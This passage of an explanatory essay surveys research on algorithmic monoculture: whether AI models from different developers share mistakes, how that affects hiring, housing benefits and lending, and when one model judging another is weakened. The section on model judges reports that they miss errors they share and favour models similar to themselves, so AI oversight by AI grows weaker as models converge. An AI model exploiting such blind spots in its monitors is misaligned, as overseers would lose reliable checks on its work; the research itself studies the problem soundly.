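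Training on separate samples may not be enough to prevent shared errors if the institutions adapt the same pretrained model. Suppose half of the available pretrained models have a weakness that leads to a wrong decision about an applicant half the time, and the other half never lead to a wrong decision about that applicant. If three institutions each choose a pretrained model at random, the probability that all three get the applicant wrong is 0.25³, or 1.6%. If they all adapt the same randomly chosen model with separate data, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5³, or 6.3%.

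### One owner or several

An agency that owns all the models combines their outputs into one decision, so what matters is how often that decision is right. When separate institutions own the models, an applicant gets several decisions and may need only one to be right. In Kuncheva and Whitaker's example with 30 cases, the majority vote is wrong on 13, but for every case at least one model is right. Three institutions that each used one of these models would therefore approve every eligible applicant at least once. An ineligible applicant would also be more likely to get approved somewhere, because one wrong approval is enough.

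The two arrangements also call for different uses of data. Suppose there are three separate samples of 1,000 cases each, and a model learns that boat dwellers qualify if its sample includes at least one of them. If a single agency pools the samples, there is a 5% chance that its model doesn't learn this. If the agency instead trains one model on each sample and takes a majority vote, there is a 31% chance that at least two models don't learn it, so pooling is much better. If three institutions each train a model on their own sample, there is again a 5% chance that none of the models learns it. An applicant who can apply to all three gets the same protection as from pooling, and the institutions don't have to share their records.

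A single owner of an ensemble can compare its models' outputs, find out where they fail together and change their weights. Separate institutions don't normally see one another's decisions, so they may not notice that they have all refused the same person. But an ensemble gives each applicant only one answer, so if several institutions shared it, they would all give the same applicant the same answer.

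## Do AI models from different developers make the same mistakes?

When institutions buy their models from different developers, an applicant benefits only if those models make mistakes about different people. Developers train language models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so the models could easily share mistakes even though the developers have separate staff, code and owners. Researchers can test this with little effort because public leaderboards keep the answers that hundreds of models gave to the same questions.

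### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two such leaderboards, one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other, HELM, from Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Excluding right answers, which always match, keeps accurate models from looking alike merely because they are accurate.

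| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (average over pairs) | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because HELM questions have three wrong options and most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

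Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who chose both models for diversity would have gained little from the second.

For a third dataset, 20 models from five developers rated how well each of 60 résumés suited each of 30 jobs, a total of 1,800 pairs. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand, subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. For models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation was about 0.65. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because the same human rating goes into every difference. If the human rater scored one résumé too low, all 20 models will seem to have scored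 it too high.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each feature of a pair relates to agreement when the other features stay the same. For HELM, the result was

agreement = 0.602 + 0.022s + 0.055a₁ + 0.054a₂ + 0.026a₁a₂,

where s is 1 if the models have the same developer and 0 if not, and a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies, in standard deviations above the average. Two average models from different developers therefore agree on 60% of their shared errors, and two average models from the same developer on 62%. Two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation better than average agree on 74%. On this leaderboard, accuracy was a much better guide to shared mistakes than the developer's name.

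The developer mattered more on Hugging Face. Models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more, and models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate agreed about 5 points more. For the résumés, more accurate models were again more correlated, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

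### Measuring similarity with probabilities

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a more elaborate measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). A language model gives a probability to each possible answer, and CAPA uses all of these probabilities instead of only the top choice. If one model gives an option 49% and another gives it 51%, CAPA treats them as nearly alike, even if their final answers differ.

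The first step is to calculate how often the two models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The second is to calculate how often two unrelated models would agree if they gave the right answer the same average probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With w wrong options, that chance agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/w.

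CAPA is the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with three wrong options. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Zero means the models agree only as much as their accuracy implies, and a negative value means they agree less.

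Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other on both question sets. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models more diverse.

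### When one model judges another

Shared mistakes also matter when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate HELM model from each developer as a judge and used its answers as the answer key for all the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked down right answers to questions it had got wrong. Some judges overrated models from their own developer by especially large amounts.

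A housing agency that uses a second model to check the first would have the same problem, and its statistics would make the first model look more accurate than it is.

In a more realistic test by Goel and colleagues, 39 models answered 8,707 questions in their own words, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is deserved, since models that resemble a good judge tend to be good themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges and was still statistically significant for all nine.

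The bias can reverse the ranking of two models. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. When a bigger Qwen model judged their written answers, it marked 71% of the small Qwen's answers as right and 67% of Llama's.

Judges from different model families can still make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges in a fact-checking system. The errors of a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a Gemma auditor did not reduce the share of incorrect results. The experiment was small, with six arrangements and two judges.

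Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from those labels. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The small models, which had already trained on the tasks, had an average accuracy of 79.2%. Learning from their labels raised the larger models' average from 75.1% to 82.5%. The gain tended to be larger when the two models' mistakes differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

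Goel and colleagues favour the explanation that each model has learned things the other hasn't. They looked at test questions that the small model got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on the true answers. After training on the small model's labels instead, the larger model got 42% of these questions right, so it had learned something from the weaker model that it had not learned from the true answers.

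Goel and colleagues argue that as models improve, people find their mistakes harder to spot and have more reason to leave the checking to another model. If better models also share more mistakes, that check becomes weaker as people depend on it more. They acknowledge that they showed only correlations. To show causation, they would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable one.

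The judges in the experiment also had no reference material. An agency could give its checking model the payslips and the regulations, and checking a calculation against these documents may be easier than producing it. This should help the model catch arithmetic errors, but it would help less if both models misread the same regulation.

### Twenty employers, twenty choices of model

Kim and colleagues also used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring. In the first simulation, up to 20 employers advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants randomly and independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each of the 20 employers used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

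If all the employers used one model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%, so using different models cut the share excluded by every employer from 75% to 20%. The 0.3% from random rankings is not a sensible target, because random rankings ignore qualifications. Some applicants in the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job. This simulation did not check them against the human ratings, so it cannot distinguish shared mistakes from sound agreement.

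When each employer used a recent model from a different developer, exclusion was somewhat higher than with randomly chosen models, but still far lower than when they all used the same model. Employers who each buy the newest system from their preferred supplier would therefore lose a little of the benefit of using different suppliers.

In a second simulation, each employer had one vacancy and each applicant could take only one job. When all employers used the same model, they were least successful at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest. They did best with the latest models, even though those models are more alike than randomly chosen ones, so accuracy mattered more than diversity in this simulation. But the applicants who found work got jobs with employers they liked better when all employers used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

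Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job when employers shared a single model, but raised it about sevenfold when rankings were random. People with little time to apply were therefore at less of a disadvantage when employers shared a model.

### Forecasts, and the people who might copy them

Models can share mistakes when forecasting events, as well as on exam questions and résumés. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the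 154 most suspicious questions.

With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). But the 0.77 is inflated, because both errors in a pair are calculated by subtracting the same outcome from the forecasts. If two people who have never met both answer "about 50%" to every question, both are about 50 percentage points too high when the event doesn't happen and about 50 points too low when it does. Their errors are therefore almost perfectly correlated, although they share no information.

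The average errors are better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would not correct the overestimate. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the community's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' predictions, but also towards the actual outcomes. After he adjusted for the movement towards outcomes, a 10-point gap between the community and the models was associated with a movement of only 0.2 points towards the models, which was not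 statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is weak evidence that people did not copy the models. A study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. The second forecast could come as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, when the three models that Spiro tested did not yet exist. Experienced forecasters on a specialist website are probably also among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

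Spiro's last result suggests influence in the other direction, from people to models. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate on the same subjects as the models do now, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. On technology, both were about 25 points too high. He infers that the models learned these biases from human writing. With so few subjects, the correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence. But if he is right, a caseworker who checks a model's decisions may share some of its misconceptions.

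### How much agreement should one expect?

To say that models agree too much, researchers need to know how much the models would agree if nothing connected them. Kim and colleagues assumed that unconnected models would choose their wrong answers at random. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that conclusions about monoculture depend heavily on this kind of assumption. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier work.

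Suppose a test question asks for the income of the claimant with two paydays in one month. It offers the right figure and three wrong ones, and one of the wrong ones is what you get by counting both payslips. Of the models that answer wrongly, 75% choose that figure and 12.5% choose each of the others. Two unrelated models that are both wrong then choose the same answer with probability

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.594.

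That is almost exactly the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. If most questions contain one tempting mistake like this, that alone would explain the HELM average, without shared training data or any other cause.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the finding about accuracy. An accurate model gets most straightforward questions right, so its errors may be concentrated on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Two accurate models would then agree more when wrong, even if they had nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues list this possibility as a limitation of their measure. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend.

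Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers from both leaderboards with a method from psychological testing called item response theory. The probability that a model gets an item right is

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how much ability matters for it, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so that a tempting wrong option counts as a hard one. When they assumed that all items were equally easy, pairs of models showed strong excess agreement, as in the earlier studies. When they let d vary, the excess shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

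This doesn't prove that the models are unconnected, because the only evidence of an item's difficulty is how the models did on it. If every model has the same weakness, the items that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common. The excess agreement almost vanished when they analysed only those models, but the OpenAI models looked alike again once they added models from other developers, some of which got the same items right. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

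Another baseline allows for each model's habits, such as favouring the first option when unsure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used such a baseline to compare GPT-4.1 with Claude models on difficult science questions. In one comparison the models had 12 wrong answers in common, too few for any excess over the baseline to be statistically significant.

The earlier evidence that models share mistakes holds up better for Hugging Face than for HELM. Jo and colleagues found two clusters of Hugging Face models that matched the models' developers and families rather than their overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. They conclude that there is some real monoculture in that dataset. They could not determine whether the HELM models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or too alike for the data to reveal what they share.

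The effect of a shared developer is also fairly certain, because it comes from comparing different pairs of models on the same questions. The claim that better models converge is less certain. Results that count errors directly don't need a baseline. If a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, it will miss that mistake, whether the two share training data or both chose the same plausible wrong answer.

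Systems can fail together simply because some cases are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A baseline that includes difficulty removes those failures from the measure of monoculture, but the claimant still gets the wrong decision from both systems. The baseline can show where to look for a remedy. If almost any model would misread a payslip, the agency needs a clearer record or a different kind of check, but a model with a different origin may be enough if the errors come from something the developers share.

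### Tests on models released in 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs, the three judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

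Using models from different developers did not visibly reduce shared mistakes. Across all pairs of leading models from different developers, including three Gemini models from Google, the average correlation was 0.42. Among the three Gemini models, it was 0.40.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, in a way that partly avoids the circularity Jo and colleagues describe. They estimated how hard each pair of answers was using a separate group of weaker, publicly downloadable models. After the adjustment, the average correlation among the leading models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Ordinary difficulty therefore explains little of the correlation, although this method would miss the difficulty of questions that mislead only strong models.

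This is based on few errors, since a judge that is right on 92% of 400 pairs makes only 32. Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors. If the key is wrong on 3% of pairs, three perfect judges will all appear to fail on exactly those pairs. Such mistakes matter little when a model is wrong a third of the time, but they could account for much of the apparent shared error among very accurate models.

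Leading and weaker models shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to the six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On the safety questions, the mixed group did better. Its vote was right on 71.3% of pairs, while the vote among those three was right on 68.0%, which is below their average accuracy as individual judges.

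Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match, which allows for some wrong options being more tempting than others. Pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than expected. The study also measured how similar two models' writing was by how much space a compression program could save by storing their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess agreement was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for those with the least similar. However, the expected agreement was calculated using each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model may account for part of the excess.

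Some comparisons give different results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's scores on 62 tasks, while a weaker group of models had an average correlation of 0.90. The scores measure how far responses drift, not whether answers are wrong, so they do not directly contradict the other results. They do show that two of the strongest models in a comparison can differ more than the weaker ones, so a buyer would have to test the specific pair of models on the intended task.

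## Are people better off when institutions use different algorithms?

Models from different developers share many but not all of their mistakes, so institutions that use different models will sometimes accept people whom others refuse. Whether this leaves people better off depends largely on whether accepting one person means refusing another. An employer with one vacancy can hire only one applicant, but a housing agency can pay everyone who qualifies.

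### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but the firms see only rankings that contain errors. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the firms' own rankings have independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

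Suppose two housing agencies each need a caseworker. Three candidates, A, B and C, are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either agency. The correct ranking is A, B, C, and a mistaken ranking is B, C, A, which puts the best candidate last. An agency's own ranking is mistaken 40% of the time, and the algorithm's is mistaken 20% of the time.

If both agencies use the algorithm, they miss A whenever it is mistaken, which is 20% of the time. If each makes its own ranking, they miss A only when both rankings are mistaken, which is 0.4², or 16% of the time. When one agency overlooks A, the other may still hire her. The two hires are therefore worth an average of 10.4 in total when the agencies make their own rankings, compared with 10.0 when both use the algorithm.

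But neither agency has a reason to keep its own ranking. The table shows how much an agency's new caseworker is worth on average.

| | The other agency uses the algorithm | The other agency makes its own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| This agency uses the algorithm | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| This agency makes its own ranking | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Each agency does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore use it and get 5.0 each, although they would get 5.2 each if neither did. The total would be highest, at 11.2, if only one agency used the algorithm, but the other could then raise its own result from 4.8 to 5.0 by switching to it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

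"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that, however accurate two competing firms' own rankings of job candidates are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each must be better on average than the second candidate on the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the other firm uses a less accurate ranking.

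These conditions don't always hold. Suppose a mistaken ranking puts the weakest candidate first, in the order C, A, B. Two agencies with separate rankings then hire C if either ranking is mistaken, while two agencies that share an equally accurate ranking hire C only if that one is mistaken. Separate rankings give weak candidates a second chance as well as strong ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan find that sharing a ranking makes no difference under Plackett-Luce, a standard model of ranking errors.

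The losses they calculate are also small. In one case with three candidates, the hires are about 4% less valuable when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, they achieve at least half the best possible total. A loss of half would still be serious, but Hedden and Raghavan expect ordinary cases to be much milder.

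### Being refused everywhere

Critics of monoculture usually worry more about applicants than employers. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary algorithmic decisions are not generally a moral problem in themselves. According to Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Creel and Hellman are concerned with arbitrariness on a scale that can exclude someone from a large part of an important area of life. People marked down by one landlord's software for having a hyphenated surname can rent from someone else, but they may have nowhere to live if every landlord uses that software. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel and Hellman propose making it illegal for one company, or one company's algorithm, to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

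*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring the problem with the same ratio as Bishop's dependency factor, which is the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A value above 1 means that the systems fail the same people more often than expected.

They then tested whether models fail more of the same people when developers build them from shared parts. Using German loan records and US census data, they trained some groups of models on a single sample and others on separate samples from the same source. Models that shared a sample generally failed more of the same people, although their error rates were almost identical to those of the other groups. The models in each group predicted different things, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance, so the experiment did not test several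 institutions making the same decision.

Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models adapted from one shared pretrained model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model's much larger training set kept the adapted models from picking up peculiarities of the smaller set of face photographs. A regulator therefore can't assume that two products fail together just because they contain the same component.

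In the census data, the measure was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

### An audit of commercial systems

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The table shows four of the eleven datasets in the audit. The expected rate is the product of the three systems' error rates.

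| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Reviews (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

In many of the datasets, the other two systems also failed on about half of the cases that the best system got wrong. Switching systems would therefore often not have helped the people affected.

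Difficulty explains some of the shared failures. The systems were more likely to fail together on faces that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that people found easy. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could account for the results if about a quarter of the cases had roughly 3.5 times the average error rate. They call these values quite extreme, although difficulty varied far more among the radar cases in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

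Improving one of three competing systems did little for people whom all three had failed. Amazon's system became more accurate on the WAIMAI reviews between 2020 and 2021, but 64.7% of the reviews it newly got right were ones that both competitors already got right, and only 11.6% were ones that both got wrong. It corrected 78 reviews that all three systems had got wrong, but it also made new mistakes on 78 reviews that both competitors got wrong, so there was no net reduction in shared failures. A company that tracks only its own error rate would see the gain in accuracy but not the lack of progress on these shared failures.

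Toups and colleagues also compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the effect was stronger for the dermatologists. Returning to human decisions therefore wouldn't necessarily give a patient a more independent second opinion. But the models' shared failures varied with skin tone. Both models failed 8.2 percentage points more often than expected under independence for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

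### More than one way to qualify

*Algorithmic Pluralism* makes a broader argument, based on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a decision point that people must pass to reach an opportunity. Fishkin discusses an imaginary society in which warriors have all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age sixteen determines who becomes a warrior. Even if every child gets the same training, a child with a talent for writing or pottery has no way to succeed.

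A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities and controls access more strictly. A severe bottleneck can be a problem even when its test is legitimate, because people who do badly on the test have no alternative. The remedy is more kinds of valued roles, more routes into them, more ways of assessing people and more than one authority in charge.

People aren't necessarily better off when institutions use different algorithms. If ten landlords use ten different algorithms that all require a British credit history, all ten will reject a recent immigrant for the same reason. A landlord who accepts rent receipts from abroad would help the immigrant more than an eleventh algorithm with the same requirement.

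### The same number of places

Toups and colleagues illustrate systemic exclusion with three companies and ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job, but if each company rejects different people, the ten can all be hired. Peng and Garg essentially reply that this depends on the number of vacancies. If the companies have only eight between them, at least two of the ten will be without a job, whichever candidates each company rejects. Bommasani and colleagues concede the same point about hiring when there are more candidates than positions.

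In an example of Peng and Garg's model, 1,000 equally good applicants apply to two employers with 250 places each, and half the applicants prefer each employer. If the employers share one score, both make offers to the same top 500 people, and each person takes the job they prefer. If the employers score applicants independently, each makes offers to its top 293. About 86 people get both offers, so 500 people again get at least one, but only 293 get their preferred job. The other 207 get their second choice.

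Applicants get two chances when the scores are separate, but each chance is less likely to succeed because the cutoff is higher. Peng and Garg prove that when shared and separate scores are equally accurate, every applicant is at least as likely to get their first choice under a shared score. In their model, everyone who gets a job under a shared score gets their first choice.

However, the shared score changes who goes without. A strong applicant who happens to get a bad score gets it everywhere. If many employers scored her separately, one of them would probably recognise how good she is. Some applicants are therefore more likely to get their first choice under a shared score, but also more likely to get nothing. Someone with savings might accept that risk, but someone about to lose their home probably would not.

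Separate scores also favour people who can apply widely, as Kim and colleagues found in their simulation with language models. In Peng and Garg's model, a shared score makes extra applications pointless because each produces the same result. They note that US students who applied to at least 15 colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school, so separate scores may disproportionately benefit people who are already well off.

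### Three candidates and two firms

Hedden and Raghavan give a simpler example. Three candidates, A, B and C, compete for one job at each of two firms, and Firm 1 hires first. If both firms use the same ranking, there are six possible rankings, and C gets no job in the two that place C last.

If the firms use separate rankings, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. Firm 1 hires someone other than C in four of its six rankings. Firm 2 then chooses between C and the other remaining candidate, and it prefers the other candidate in three of its six rankings. C therefore gets no job in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 combinations, which is again one third.

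The example shows that rejection by one firm under monoculture doesn't have to mean rejection by all, because the first firm's runner-up can be the second firm's top remaining choice. But it treats every ranking as equally likely, as though nothing were known about the candidates or the algorithms. With three interchangeable candidates and two jobs, each candidate's chance of missing out is one third under any system. Someone who has had a career break, and knows that the shared algorithm penalises career breaks, has reason to expect a higher chance of missing out.

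Hedden and Raghavan consider how knowledge of the available algorithms' biases affects the risk of excluding a whole group. If every available algorithm puts one group or another at the bottom, a single shared algorithm is certain to exclude some group, while a mixture may not. If no algorithm has such an extreme bias, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones could do so by chance. They conclude that it is far from clear whether a shared algorithm or a mixture is riskier.

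These possibilities don't seem equally worrying. In their example of 100 candidates and 90 jobs, the probability that random rankings leave out every member of a particular group of ten is about one in 17 trillion. A strongly biased algorithm is much more likely than that. Hedden and Raghavan do make a good practical argument for monoculture, that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when results depend on only one ranking.

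They also question whether separate algorithms would spread unemployment more evenly over time. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still without a job. Polyculture can therefore leave out the same person repeatedly, though this example doesn't show that it usually does.

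Creel's preferred remedy, in an unpublished manuscript, is for each firm to add some randomness when it screens applications, so that more people reach a human recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is often of little use to an applicant unless it also changes who gets the job.

### When there is no fixed number of places

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that more people would find work under polyculture if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but they dismiss this as imagining a world with more jobs. However, a housing benefit without a quota does go to everyone who qualifies.

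Suppose 1,000 eligible and 1,000 ineligible tenants each ask three institutions for help, and each institution wrongly decides 10% of the cases in each group. If all three use the same algorithm, 100 eligible tenants get no help from anyone. If their errors are independent, only one eligible tenant is refused everywhere, but the number of ineligible tenants who get help from at least one institution rises from 100 to 271. Systems with partly shared errors would fall between these results. The exclusion argument therefore applies to benefits, but reducing wrongful refusals in this way also increases wrongful payments.

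This protects tenants only if they can apply somewhere else. Usually only one agency can award a particular benefit, so the alternatives are a council hardship fund or a charity. If the hardship fund spends all of a fixed annual budget, helping one more tenant leaves less for others, and Hedden and Raghavan's argument applies again.

Hedden and Raghavan treat lending as similar to hiring, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and a borrower can't usually take out two mortgages on one house. This approximation is reasonable for a lender with a fixed sum, but less convincing for one that approves everyone with an estimated default risk below 5% and raises more money when it finds more such customers. If lenders like that used separate models, more people would get loans, including some who couldn't repay them. Hedden and Raghavan don't offer data on how closely real lenders resemble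 either case.

The cases in Toups and colleagues' audit have no quota either. Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't reduce another's chance of a correct diagnosis, so fewer shared errors would mean fewer people whom every system fails. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. The exception they discuss is film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They expect juries to differ, though, because otherwise nobody would watch the later ceremonies.

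### What separate institutions can learn

Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by a different objection to monoculture, that it makes poorer use of information. Peng and Garg show that as the number of employers with independent scores grows, almost everyone hired is among the best applicants, even if each employer's scores are unreliable. An applicant needs only one score above the bar, so her highest score determines whether she is hired. Suppose each score can be up to half a point too high or too low. With many employers, nearly every applicant gets at least one score that is almost half a point too high, so ranking applicants by their highest scores puts them in roughly the right order. If employers share one score, any error in it affects the applicant at all of them, however many there are.

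This result depends on very large errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan report a later proof by Peng and Garg that if extreme errors are common enough, everyone's chance of a job becomes the same regardless of ability. The result also requires employers' errors to be independent, but the errors made by people and by commercial models are far from independent.

Separate institutions may also learn more about unusual candidates. Hedden and Raghavan study this with a bandit problem, in which people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may stop choosing it and never learn that it is better. For example, if the first two graduates that employers hire from a small college do badly, employers who share their records may never hire a third.

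When people share all their records, one unlucky start can mislead everyone, whereas if they form separate groups with their own records, another group may have better luck. In simulations of 1,000 choices, failures to identify the better option were less common when there were more separate groups. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that separate groups do better over a long enough period.

Hiring is somewhat different because firms can't all employ the same person, so some have to try lower-ranked candidates. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information still made better choices and learned more than firms that shared an ordinary ranking. Hedden and Raghavan add that the advantage may be smaller in practice because large online platforms already test options that look less promising, and people with unusual tastes try some of them unintentionally.

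### Could one ensemble do as well?

Their answer to the information objection is that everyone could share an ensemble built from all the separate algorithms. They simulated this with 1,000 candidates, averaging the firms' separate estimates of each candidate and giving every firm the result. The ensemble led to the best hires, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. An ensemble uses every firm's estimate in each decision, while under polyculture each firm uses only its own. In the simulation of repeated hiring, firms sharing an ensemble made much better hires than firms using separate algorithms and learned about as much. Averaging also discourages applicants from gaming a test, because a trick that raises one score has only a small effect on the average.

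Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would be practical. If one employer uses a personality test and another looks at social media, the ensemble's designer has to collect both kinds of information for every candidate, even if each adds little to the other. To reproduce the variety of human judgement, the designer would have to ask every hiring manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. They expect competition to limit the damage from an ordinary shared ranking, since a firm with new information can find good candidates its rivals missed. But this advantage also gives the firm a reason to keep its information out of the ensemble.

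An ensemble also removes some of the protection that separate institutions provide. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations compare the quality of hires when everything works as intended. Suppose that the housing agency, the hardship fund and the charity each accept anyone who scores at least 60 out of 100, and that models from three suppliers normally all give the same score to any one applicant. A faulty update then takes 30 points off every score from one supplier's model.

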